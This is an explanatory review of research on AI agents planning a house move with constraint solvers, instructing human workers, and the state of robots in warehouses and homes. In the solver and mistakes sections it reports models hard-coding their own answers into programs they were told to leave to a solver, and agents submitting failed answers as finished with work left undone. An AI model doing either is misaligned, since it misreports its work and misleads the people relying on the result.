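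SCHEDBench forbade tools, code and written-out reasoning, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The benchmark's scores are therefore better evidence of which kinds of scheduling are hard than of what a current agent can achieve with time and software.

### Translating the request for a solver

A solver is a program that searches for a schedule meeting all the constraints. An agent that uses one does not choose the times itself. It lists the steps, durations and constraints in a form the solver can read. Let P, A, L and K be the times, in hours after midnight, at which packing, taking furniture apart, loading and the key handover start. Part of the move then looks like this:

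P ≥ 8 and A ≥ 8

L ≥ P + 3 and L ≥ A + 1.5

L ≥ 11 and L + 1.5 ≤ 13

K + 0.5 ≤ 18

The second line makes loading wait for both workers, the third keeps it within the lift booking, and the last is the landlord's deadline. The solver searches for times that satisfy every line and finish the move as early as possible. It can often prove that no shorter schedule exists. If the packer turns out to need three and a half hours, the agent changes one number and runs the solver again.

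Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, measured how much a solver helps as jobs grow. They generated 600 task graphs with 5 to 100 steps, turned them into written descriptions with realistic durations, and calculated the right answer from the critical path. Four fairly light models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, had to find the shortest valid schedule. When the models wrote the schedules themselves, accuracy fell from 96% at 5 steps to 5% at 100. When they translated the job for CP-SAT, a solver from Google, accuracy was still 83% at 100 steps. On an older set of everyday tasks, with a median of six steps, the models scored 94.4% on their own and 97.5% with the solver. A single move is therefore small enough for either method, but a company coordinating a dozen moves with the same three vans has good reason to use a solver.

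The format of the translation made an even larger difference. When Zhang and colleagues had the models write in PDDL, a standard planning language, for a different solver, average accuracy was only about 5%. "Clean after loading" is one line in CP-SAT's format, but in PDDL the translation must specify that loading leaves the flat empty, that cleaning needs an empty flat, and that a clean flat is part of the goal. If any of these is missing, the solver may plan a different job. The PDDL versions kept only about 10% of the dependencies, compared with 99% for CP-SAT.

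The models could extract the needed information from the descriptions well enough. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3% when they wrote a plain list of steps, durations and dependencies, and a fixed program converted it into PDDL.

The solver helped less consistently on harder problems with limited resources. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) compared the two methods on 300 SCHEDBench problems. The table shows how often some of the models reached a valid schedule.

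| Model | Writes the schedule | Writes code for a solver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0% | 12.0% |

Ten of the thirteen models did better with the solver and three did worse. Gemini 3 Flash did worse because about three quarters of its attempts failed before producing a schedule. GPT-5.5 found slightly fewer valid schedules with the solver, but at least half of them matched the best known finishing time, while the median schedule it wrote unaided took 37% longer than the best known.

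Sharma and Sharma then replaced open-ended code with a small language of seven statements, such as "task", "resource" and "before", which a fixed program turned into solver code. The score of Qwen3.5 27B, a fairly small model, rose from 21.7% to 55.3%, about level with the best results in the table. Both this result and the PDDL experiment show that an agent makes fewer mistakes when it fills in a simple list and ordinary software does the rest of the translation.

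No format can make up for a constraint the agent never wrote down. Sharma and Sharma write that a solver "optimizes only the formalization it receives". Suppose the agent leaves out the lift. Loading from 11:00 to 12:30 still happens to fit the booking. But if packing takes four hours, the solver moves loading to 12:00 to 13:30, and the crew loses the lift half an hour before finishing.

The model may also do the solver's work itself and copy its own answer into the program. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 programs from three models, together with the reasoning that preceded them. The tasks included arranging meetings and fitting visits to several people into a day. The models were instructed to leave the solving to the program, but 85% of the reasoning texts contained attempts to solve the problem. Most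 of the programs still worked out the answer themselves, so these attempts were only wasted effort. About 9% of the programs copied some or all of the model's answer, and 19 simply printed a wrong answer. When the model's answer was wrong but the program did its own search, the program was right about a third of the time.

Testing the output does not reveal a copied answer that happens to be correct. If a program for planning a move contains "load at 11:00" as a fixed answer, it will still print 11:00 after somebody corrects the packing time. To address this, Amonkar and colleagues replaced the numbers with placeholders and gave the program the actual values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving in the reasoning texts without lowering accuracy.

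A solver can also establish that no schedule exists. With four hours of packing and the lift rule in place, loading cannot end before 13:30, so the constraints contradict each other. The solver can return the ones that conflict, but a tenant would struggle to read them. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a system for factories in which a language model explains the conflict and proposes a change. A person has to approve the change before the solver tries again. The system handled all four solvable planning requests correctly and proposed concrete repairs for three of four impossible ones. The test was very small, but the same division of work makes sense for a move. The agent can find out that the lift is available until 14:00 for an extra fee, and the tenant can decide whether to pay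 it.

### Plans that depend on facts the agent has to find

In all the scheduling tests so far, the problem description contained the durations and constraints. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test from Alibaba's Qwen team, makes agents look some of them up. In each of its 120 travel tasks, available in Chinese and English, the agent must plan a trip of several days to the minute, with a budget. It has nine search tools and a database with thousands of trains, hotels, restaurants and sights. Some constraints are in the request, such as a three-star hotel with a washing machine. The agent can discover others only by searching, such as a museum being closed on the planned day.

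GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting did best, producing fully correct plans in 35.0% of cases, compared with 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's score fell to 0.4%. The successful approach took about 224 tool calls per task. These scores are for models from 2025.

GPT-5.2 did well on individual requirements despite its low total. The checks on whether a plan was feasible fell into eight groups, and a plan passed a group only if it passed every check in it. GPT-5.2's plans passed 88.5% of the groups on average, and met all of the traveller's personal requirements in 83.3% of tasks. If failures in these nine areas were independent, about 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or 31%, of plans would pass everything, which is close to the actual figure. A modest failure rate in each area is thus enough to produce most of the gap between the individual scores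 and the total, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it to difficulty in combining correct decisions into a coherent plan. A planner can therefore gain a lot by checking a finished schedule one requirement at a time and correcting only what fails.

### How mistakes show up

A schedule that omits a constraint usually still looks complete. In the failed trips that Zhang and colleagues examined for DeepPlanning, agents often failed to look up the travel time between two places, and did so more often when there were more places to visit. The schedule in the table similarly leaves out the tenant's half-hour drive back to the old flat. If she stays at the new flat until unloading ends at 14:30, she cannot hand over the keys at the old one at that time, and the landlord will get them at 15:30. She would still meet an 18:00 deadline but would miss one at 15:00.

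When Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to standard planning tasks in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, the performance of four reasoning models roughly halved, whether they planned directly or translated the task into a formal language. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026) observed in *RunAgent* that models told to do something for all items in a set usually do it for only some. For example, an agent asked to give a tenant's new address to all her utilities might miss the gas company. Their system for carrying out written plans, also called RunAgent, turns such an instruction into a separate step for each item. It also lists the constraints at the start and checks each step against the relevant ones.

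An invented duration is harder to spot, because "packing: 3 hours" looks the same whether the packer supplied it or the agent made it up. There is some direct evidence that models judge time poorly. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models how long they would take to do a task, and the median estimates from GPT-5 and GPT-4o were four to six times too long. The models predicted times typical of people for work that took them a few seconds. This is a reason not to trust a duration without a source, although it doesn't show that models would misjudge a packer's time. *BRIDGE* (2026) asked models to estimate how long human experts would need for a task, and its prompts included reference examples covering the expected range of difficulty. For a move, the agent could use recorded packing times from flats of a similar size in the same way.

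The critical path shows which estimates need this effort. An hour's error in the estimate for taking the furniture apart would not matter. For packing, a range is more useful than a single number, because an agent that writes down only "3 hours" will not notice the risk of running late. If any time between 2.5 and 4 hours is equally likely, packing will take more than 3.5 hours one time in three, in which case the crew will lose the lift before it has finished loading.

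Errors in DeepPlanning included planning flights for four people when only two tickets were left, and finding the right price but putting a different one in the plan. If an agent assumes a booking that nobody has confirmed, the mistake may go unnoticed until the crew arrives and finds the lift locked. In a schedule, an unconfirmed booking appears as a time and a name without a reference number or a reply. The agent should therefore record whether each booking is proposed, requested or confirmed, and should not tell the crew to come until the lift is confirmed. Even a confirmed booking can fail, for example because the van is late.

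Agents may also report that a job is finished when it isn't. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 business tasks in which later activities depended on earlier results and shared resources. On larger tasks, the agents more often submitted a failed final answer with much of the work undone, even though they had tool calls left. So a tenant should ask for the list of confirmations rather than accept a message that everything is arranged.

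An agent that forgets a rule partway through a job will follow it in the first days of planning and break it later. Suppose the cleaner asks on the morning of the move to come at 17:00 instead. The agent should refuse, because cleaning has to start by 15:30 to meet the landlord's deadline. If the agent has forgotten the deadline, it will agree, and the landlord will get the keys at 19:30.

A model that can read more text at once does not necessarily avoid this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, separates the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can attend to, and whether information lasts from one session to the next. Each can vary independently of the others. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, 2026) describes an agent that keeps information between sessions in a set of summary files, each covering a longer period than the one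 below it. The agent spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result, with a person checking in once a day, and continued without losing track every time its working memory was reset. This was a single project, and research projects rarely depend on when someone else, such as a cleaner, is available.

A stored rule is useful only if the agent looks at it at the right moment. In *Who Schedules Agent Memory?*, Zhuang, Liu and Ren (2026) attach stored information to events, so that software delivers it when a matching event occurs. The software could show the agent the landlord's deadline whenever the agent is about to change the cleaner's time. A solver offers similar protection, because the deadline stays in its list of constraints and applies at every run, as long as the agent edits the list instead of rewriting it from memory.

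## Giving people instructions they can carry out

Once the agent has confirmed the lift, the van and the crew, it has to tell each person what to do. Suppose it sends the packer this message:

> Please pack the flat and have everything ready for the movers. Be careful with fragile items.

The packer could follow this instruction exactly and still ruin the schedule. She doesn't know when loading starts, that the crew has the lift only from 11:00 to 13:00, or that the microwave belongs to the landlord. If she runs out of boxes, she has to guess whether she may buy more. A better instruction has six parts.

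| Part | What the packer reads |
|---|---|
| Goal | By 11:00, everything small enough to box is in closed, labelled boxes in the hall. The crew starts loading then, and we lose the lift at 13:00. |
| Steps | Start with the kitchen, which takes longest. Write the room in the new flat on two sides of each box. Keep a clear path to the front door. |
| Limits | Leave the microwave and the curtains, which belong to the landlord. Leave the blue folder, which the tenant will carry herself. Keep every box under 20 kg. |
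| What you may change without asking | The order of the rooms, how you fill the boxes, and up to $20 for more boxes or tape. |
| What to report | At 9:30, which rooms are finished. At any time, anything broken, or that you expect to finish after 11:00. |
| Whom to call | The tenant about what to keep or throw away. The crew leader about anything too heavy or awkward. This number about times and bookings. |

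The goal includes the reason for the deadline, so the packer can make sensible choices the agent didn't foresee. If she is running late at 10:30, she can box the books first and label them while the crew loads. A reason also makes the instruction more credible. One of the Uber and Lyft drivers described earlier declined a request that looked like a mistake and that the app hadn't explained.

Without the permissions, the packer might stop work over a roll of tape while the tenant is driving and can't answer. The 9:30 report comes early enough for the agent to send a second packer, whereas by 11:00 it would be too late to do much about a delay.

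### Steps or a goal

The agent also has to decide how much detail to give. It could spell out every step, telling the person to take the mattress off the bed, undo the four corner bolts with the 5 mm key and put the bolts in the bag. Or it could ask the person to get the bed through a 75 cm doorway in pieces that somebody can put back together this afternoon, and leave the method to them.

Step-by-step instructions suit a novice if the movements are simple and the object matches the description. A novice taking apart a bed will get stuck if it is held together by wooden pegs that the instructions don't mention, while an experienced mover who knows the goal will see the pegs and work out what to do. Stating a goal therefore suits skilled workers, and places that vary in ways the agent can't see.

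Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, studied recordings of people doing practical tasks while a human instructor watched through a camera and talked to them. In one set of recordings, people had received a recipe beforehand, could mostly work at their own pace, and needed a further instruction after 12.9% of completed steps. In the other set, people relied on the instructor throughout and needed one after 65.9%. The tasks also differed between the sets, so the recipe may not explain the whole gap.

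An agent can easily send 26 messages, but it has to know when the worker has finished each step. Whenever it doesn't, the worker has to wait. With a mixed crew, the agent could give the goal to the crew leader and let her direct the novices.

### Kaufman's case for directing people before robots

If agents can guide novices through unfamiliar work, they could change physical jobs before robots can do them. *Teleoperated Humans* (Jeff Kaufman, 2026) argues that this will happen because many movements that are hard for robots are easy for people, there are strong economic reasons to have software direct people, and people can do things that law or custom would not let an AI system do.

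Satellite navigation already divides work this way. The software chooses the route, and the driver controls the car and deals with the traffic. Kaufman thinks navigation came early because so many people drive that companies could justify building software just for navigation. But no navigation system could give instructions that would let a non-driver drive through a city, because a driver has to react immediately and mistakes can kill people.

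Kaufman's main example is his own attempt to get a music app, Whistle Synth, into Apple's Mac App Store. He asked an AI agent to walk him through the process. The agent worked out what was required, changed the program to meet Apple's rules, built it and wrote instructions for him. He registered as a developer, tidied up the store description and recorded a demonstration video that involved whistling. Much of the time he clicked where the agent told him to. Apple accepted the app at the first attempt, which Kaufman is sure he could not have managed alone.

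He was both the end user and an intermediate worker. As he points out, nearly all the work took place on a computer, so the example shows how an agent can direct a person but not how well this works for physical jobs such as plumbing and wiring.

Kaufman expects the approach to suit jobs where the movements are fairly simple, timing is not critical, and people earn a lot for their knowledge and judgement. His examples are electricians, mechanics, healthcare technicians and inspectors. Electricians learn largely by working under an expert's eye, and he thinks most of his readers could do most of an electrician's work with an expert looking over their shoulder. An AI system connected to a camera in the worker's glasses could take the expert's place. Packing for a house move meets the first two conditions, but packers earn little for their knowledge, so a company would save little by replacing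 them with novices directed by AI.

In Kaufman's illustration, the novices do 90% of the work and some of the former professionals do the remaining 10%. Suppose a professional costs $50 an hour and a novice $20. If the novices are just as fast, the average cost of an hour's work falls from $50 to 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $50 = $23, not counting the cost of the AI. The saving would disappear if the novices took two and a half times as long as the professionals.

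Kaufman adds the condition that people can easily separate the two kinds of work. A company can tell a new thermostat from a complete rewiring when the customer books the job. It is harder when a novice opens an ordinary socket and finds scorched insulation, because recognising the danger takes some of the knowledge she lacks. If neither she nor the AI notices it, nobody calls the professional. Kaufman also expects licensing to affect which jobs change first. Heating and air-conditioning technicians, who usually need no licence, would come before electricians, and surgeons would come later still.

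He expects the change to be very productive but considers it mostly bad, mainly because AI advances would lead to further AI advances more quickly. He thinks society would have less time to prepare, companies would be more likely to deploy immature technology widely, and in the worst case AI would kill everyone. He also expects the jobs to be frustrating while agents delegate badly, and fairly mindless once they do it well. His main worry, about speed, assumes that agents can direct people effectively, so evidence that they do it badly would weaken both that worry and his forecast.

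Robots could also shorten the period in which directing people is the better option. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) expects researchers to test many language models as robot controllers this year. He writes that the old obstacles, including slow responses and poor spatial understanding, are starting to disappear.

### A trial with 153 novices

The most relevant large experiment took place in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Everyone could use the internet, but only one group, of 77 people, could also use AI, in the form of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them a goal for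 each task but no method, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Three of the tasks formed the core set. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the set, and the difference was not significant. Too few people finished for the trial to show whether AI affected the completion rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

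In the secondary results, the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. In one core task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in that task was larger and statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

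The models were from mid-2025 and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was added only for the last two weeks. Much stronger models have since replaced them all.

Unlike the AI in Kaufman's proposal, the models in the trial answered questions but did not watch the participants or tell them what to do next. Participants had to work out what to ask, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better in the one task where the researchers could check this. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about novices under constant direction than about novices who can consult an expert source, for whom access to knowledge was often not enough.

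Access to AI made much more difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight sets of biology tasks. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert results. Models working alone often did better than novices with AI, so the person was sometimes holding the AI back, whereas the laboratory work needed a person to carry it out.

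Skill in using AI may matter as well. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people studied a technical subject. The gains from AI depended on how well people could question a model and filter and verify its answers. People who were poor at this gained little or did worse, although giving participants a map of the main concepts narrowed the differences in results. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict the gains. A worker who gets instructions from an agent does not have to think of the right question, but she still has to notice when an instruction is wrong.

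### Technicians and factory workers

The best evidence that AI helps beginners most comes from office work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by 15% on average, and by up to 30% for the less experienced. Nobody seems to have published a comparable field trial with repairers, technicians or assembly workers.

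The Harvard economist Christopher Stanton thinks that among heating and cooling technicians, beginners will often gain most from AI, but a technician with 20 years' experience may gain more if it takes over her parts orders and paperwork (interview with Krane, *Christopher Stanton on What 'Reshaped, Not Replaced' Really Means for the Trades*). He trusts systems that combine a model trained on past service calls with a fixed lookup of facts about each brand and model, which keeps the AI from inventing a part number. These are opinions rather than findings, and Stanton advises a company that sells AI to the trade.

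Companies already use AI in this kind of work. KTVZ, a news outlet, describes technicians who use AI on site to diagnose faults and to find in seconds information that used to mean searching up to five 60-page manuals. McKinsey's *Rewiring maintenance with gen AI* describes a factory assistant that uses failure logs and manuals to produce illustrated troubleshooting guides. Machine operators use the guides to handle routine faults without calling a maintenance specialist, which is close to Kaufman's 90/10 split. But this is a consultancy's account of a success, and it doesn't show how operators with different levels of experience would have done without the assistant.

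The trade publication Customer Experience Dive reports that the most immediate effect of field-service software has been to reduce technicians' paperwork. This fits Stanton's point about experienced workers, and it means a company can become more productive without the AI telling technicians how to do the physical work.

Research on guidance is at an early stage. Simeone (2025) describes an experimental assembly bench where cameras film the work from above and from the side, and workers receive instructions, error warnings and corrections. *New Technologies and Productivity*, the registration of a planned trial with German apprentices, notes how little researchers know about the effects of generative AI on middle-skilled workers, but the trial itself covers IT and clerical apprentices rather than manual workers. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*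 (2024) points out that workers' opinions are also hard to find out, because a manager is often present when researchers study a factory.

### Skill that is hard to put into words

Some of an experienced mover's skill is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words. When she feels a sofa begin to tip, she shifts her grip before she could explain why. An agent can write "keep the sofa level on the stairs", but that instruction leaves out most of what she does.

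Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including every AI model. The researchers suggest that demonstrations may convey manual technique and judgement by eye better than text does. But one task they had expected to be hard because it relied on these skills proved easier than they thought, even for people without AI, so tacit knowledge may matter less in some jobs than outsiders assume.

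Some skills are easier to teach through movement. *Exploring Accelerated Skill Acquisition via Tandem Training for Colonoscopy* (2025) compared novices who practised steering a colonoscope with an expert's guidance to novices who practised without it. Between their first and last unassisted attempts, the guided novices cut their time by 53.4% on average and the others by 6.2%.

A camera shows the agent some of what an expert standing nearby would see, such as which tool the worker has picked up, but not how heavy a box is or how hard a rusted bolt is to turn. *EgoInstruct* (2025) found that models could accurately divide video of face-to-face teaching into steps, but it left extracting the tips and tacit knowledge missing from manuals to future work.

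Correcting a worker in real time is harder than dividing a video into steps. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos of cooking, handling objects, daily tasks and exercise. At each test moment, the model had to give an instruction, confirm a finished step, correct a mistake or stay silent. Models were better at giving the next instruction than at correcting mistakes. In one video, a person making a pizza in a mug needed to be told to use marinara sauce, not salsa. One model instead praised the choice of pizza sauce and said how much to add.

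Gemini 3 Pro missed about a third of the moments when it should have spoken, and spoke at about half of the moments when it should have stayed silent. (Liu and colleagues give 22% for the missed moments, which is their share of all moments tested.) In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness in five systems, including the newer Gemini 3.8 Live, released that September. They scored unprompted help from 0 to 1 for being both correct and timely. Every AI system scored below 0.07, while human instructors scored above 0.88.

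The scoring exaggerates this gap because Zhao and colleagues based the standard on what the same human instructors had done, so an AI system got no credit for good advice the instructor had not also given. In one set of recordings, Gemini's score rose from 0.06 to 0.26 when the researchers told it when to speak, and to 0.35 when they also told it what had just happened. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in noticing that the person needed help. The systems generally did better when somebody asked them a question.

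For now, a worker on camera should not take the agent's silence as approval. The packer could send the agent a photo of her first finished box and ask whether it is right before she packs thirty more the same way.

Better tools can reduce how much skill anyone has to explain. Kardoudi (2026), in *New excavator interface lets rookies match veteran operators on day one*, reports that beginners matched experts within a single session using a controller from MIT engineers. The operator grips the controller as if it were the excavator's bucket and moves it with natural arm movements. Similarly, in a house move, a packer who has a wardrobe box with a hanging rail doesn't need to know how to fold a suit.

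### Workers who only follow instructions

Kaufman made no effort to learn how to submit an app. He compares the experience to following directions through a city he doesn't expect to visit again. Following instructions without learning the task makes sense for a job a person does once, and a tenant who moves every ten years loses little by forgetting how to take a bed apart. But a mover who works this way every day may lose skills she no longer uses, and a beginner may never acquire them.

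In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani, 2026), 1,174 adults worked on a business problem with or without an AI assistant, then all did another exercise without AI. The assistant helped people at every level of education, and those with less education gained most. In the exercise without AI, underlying differences in skill still affected how well people did. This is a reason not to judge what workers have learned by what they produce with help, though it isn't evidence that anyone lost a skill.

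*Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) found that system administrators could use AI to complete advanced tasks without the practice, troubleshooting and mistakes that normally build expertise. AI also raised expectations of how much they should get done, without allowing for the time they spent checking its output. Manual work may differ. A packer who follows instructions all day still gets practice wrapping plates, but less practice deciding what to pack first or what to do when the boxes run out.

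Kaufman's 90/10 split depends on people continuing to learn how to make those decisions. The professionals who handle the difficult 10% learned much of their trade by doing the other 90%. He cites apprenticeship as evidence that novices can work under direction, but an apprenticeship is meant to teach novices to work without it. If directed novices take over all the routine work, companies will have to train their specialists in some other way.

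The plumbing and heating magazine Contractor recommends using AI for repetitive preparation to give senior technicians more time to coach apprentices in judgement and decisions. It also recommends measuring how long apprentices take to work competently on their own. A moving company could count how many instructions each worker needs per move and, as the number falls, give her goals instead of steps. If she still needs as many after fifty moves, she has learned little, even if every move finished on time.

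## Physical work and local judgement

The people who do the physical steps of a job also notice facts missing from the plan and decide what to do about them. A person usually does all three without thinking of them as separate, but a machine may be good at one and poor at another.

| | Moving objects | Noticing a fact the plan lacks | Choosing what to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| House move | Carrying a wardrobe downstairs | The banister sticks out at the turn | Taking the wardrobe's doors off, or using the balcony |
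| Shop | Putting milk in the fridge | The fridge is warm | Moving the milk to another fridge, or throwing it away |
| Repair visit | Fitting a new dishwasher pump | The wall behind the dishwasher is wet | Turning off the water and telling the owner before going on |

A robot can be able to move an object but fail to work out which object to move. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) tested π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and instructions into movements. When the instruction named the object, such as the eggplant, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. When the instruction described the object instead, for instance as something that belongs in ratatouille, the robot failed all 20 times. A system in which an agent planned for the robot succeeded every time. The tasks were few and simple, but the robot's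 grip evidently did not cause the failures.

People can still be responsible for noticing problems after a machine has taken over the handling. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon warehouse where a person checks each product for damage, an open box or an expired date before a robot pushes it into a crowded fabric shelf. In other workplaces, people notice problems by ear or by touch. The Chinese outlet Chao News (潮新闻, 2026) mentions chemical workers who know at once what a certain vibration means, and mechanics who adjust the angle by hand when a nut isn't quite standard.

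Software that chooses actions also has to plan before some of the relevant facts exist. In *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a language model directed small crews of robots. In one task, a ground vehicle's destination depended on what a drone found. Even when the model was given more information about the robots and the rules, more than 20% of its orders were invalid. A fixed program checked each order just before a robot carried it out and blocked all the invalid ones. When a step failed, the system stopped and reported the failure, but a moving crew that did this at every obstacle might not finish the job.

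### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

How well a robot does a task depends largely on whether it has practised it. *π0.7* (2026), a report on a newer Physical Intelligence model, gives success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and 60% to 80% for new tasks or familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them. In four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen, the model followed instructions to tidy up, use furniture and wipe up spills much more reliably than its predecessors. For longer new tasks, such as toasting a bagel, a person had to talk it through the steps.

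The same model folded shirts successfully in 80% of attempts on a type of robot for which it had no folding data. Ten experienced operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts when steering that robot through the task for the first time. But they had to use the robot's grippers, and people fold shirts much more easily with their hands.

Changes to a room affect a robot less when it has been trained on the task itself. *WLA³* (2026) trained a model on demonstrations of six tasks, then tested it with the objects moved and the lighting and background changed. The model still succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for π0.5.

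Packing is much harder, and it makes up most of a house move. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested robot-control programs in simulation on hidden layouts, before and after a round of improvement.

| Simulated task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking bowls | 0% | 86.4% |
| Fastening screws | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| Folding clothes | 40.9% | 59.1% |
| Plugging in a charger | 11.4% | 22.7% |
| Packing objects into a box | 2.3% | 6.8% |
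| Storing a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

Some of these rates rose so fast that a list of what robots can't do may soon be out of date. The rates also depend on the method and the set-up. In *X2Real* (2026), another simulated test, four robot models often had almost no success with screws or chargers. One model's overall rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from its training.

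Errors also add up over a whole task. In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a language-model planner in charge of a real humanoid robot. The system passed 92% of tests of single actions, 72% of tests that combined actions, and 63.3% of complete tasks. Independent errors at the single-action rate would produce about the same decline over a task of five or six actions.

Promotional videos are weaker evidence than any of these tests. For *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), Token Runner checked ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from the company Figure, stated that the robot was acting by itself. Five gave no indication either way, and none stated when a person was steering. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research up to August 2026 and concluded that robotics had established "bounded feasibility rather than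 unattended open-world reliability".

### Robots at work in warehouses and factories

Robots do best where a company can redesign the work around them. Amazon's stowing robot, for example, works differently from a person. One machine pulls back the elastic bands across a shelf, a thin metal plank makes room between the products, and small conveyor belts in the gripper feed the new item in. Of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse, 85.9% succeeded, 9.3% failed harmlessly, and 4.8% caused a defect, usually by dropping something. In March 2025, the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor.

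One person feeds three of these robots. If each keeps up its rate, together they stow 672 items an hour, nearly three times as many as the person would stow by hand. But other people have to deal with the defects. At the rates Hudson and colleagues report, each robot causes about 13 an hour, or one every five minutes. Many happen because the robot doesn't sense that a soft or thin item has failed to go in.

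In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) evaluated a new method for Amazon's package-picking robots on more than 2 million picks and found 20% fewer failures.

A reliable robot can still be too slow. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) describes a robot for stocking supermarket shelves that handled 98.3% of objects correctly but took 68 seconds for each, about ten times as long as people took. People gave almost three times as much value for money as the robot working alone, and nine times as much as a robot that a person steered. The researchers assumed a cheap robot, costing $25,000 for 5,000 hours of use.

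Humanoid robots can work in spaces built for people. Agility Robotics' Digit, which carries bins, is among the best documented. According to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026), Digits have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about as much as 31 full-time employees work in a year. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 bins at a warehouse in Georgia. At a BMW plant, Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in 11 months. Sellers notes that each of these deployments covers one task in one controlled area. According to *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, a summary by the market blog New Market Pitch (2026), Digits work in cages or separate zones because they can't yet detect people.

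Robots are at an earlier stage in factory work with soft materials. The head of Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing equipment, told Chao News that its humanoid robot could do only simple loading and unloading, at 20% to 30% of a person's efficiency. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that separating two pieces of fabric is difficult because too much force distorts the cloth, and with too little the robot can't pick it up.

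Agility rents out its Digit robot for about $8,500 a month, which is $50 an hour if the robot works a single shift, or about 170 hours a month. The investment firm Dynamo estimates that the robot costs the same as warehouse labour if it works about 330 hours a month, or roughly $26 an hour. The comparison is fair only if the robot is as fast as a person. At half the speed, each bin would cost twice as much to move.

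Estimates of how many humanoids do real work vary widely. Sellers cites the research firm IDC, which counted almost 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. About 30% of them, or some 7,500, went into real-world work, and most of the rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. TechNode (2026) reports a count of 19,100 robots for the same months, with more than 70% for industrial and commercial use. The two sources may classify exhibitions and data collection differently.

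Larger deployments are mostly still plans. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a four-year warehouse programme that depends on successful trials. The consultancy Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028.

### Home robots with remote operators

NEO, made by 1X, is one of the first humanoid robots on sale for home use. It costs $20,000 to buy or about $500 a month to rent. Notebookcheck reports that 1X plans to deliver the first ones to private customers in the US by the end of 2026. NEO can reportedly carry about 25 kg, which is enough for a 20 kg box of books, but that doesn't show that it can pack the box or take it downstairs.

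When 1X launched its NEO robot in October 2025, every chore needed a remote operator who watched through the robot's cameras, according to DroneXL (2025). A year later, the Russian magazine Computerra (Компьютерра, 2026) still described a robot controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

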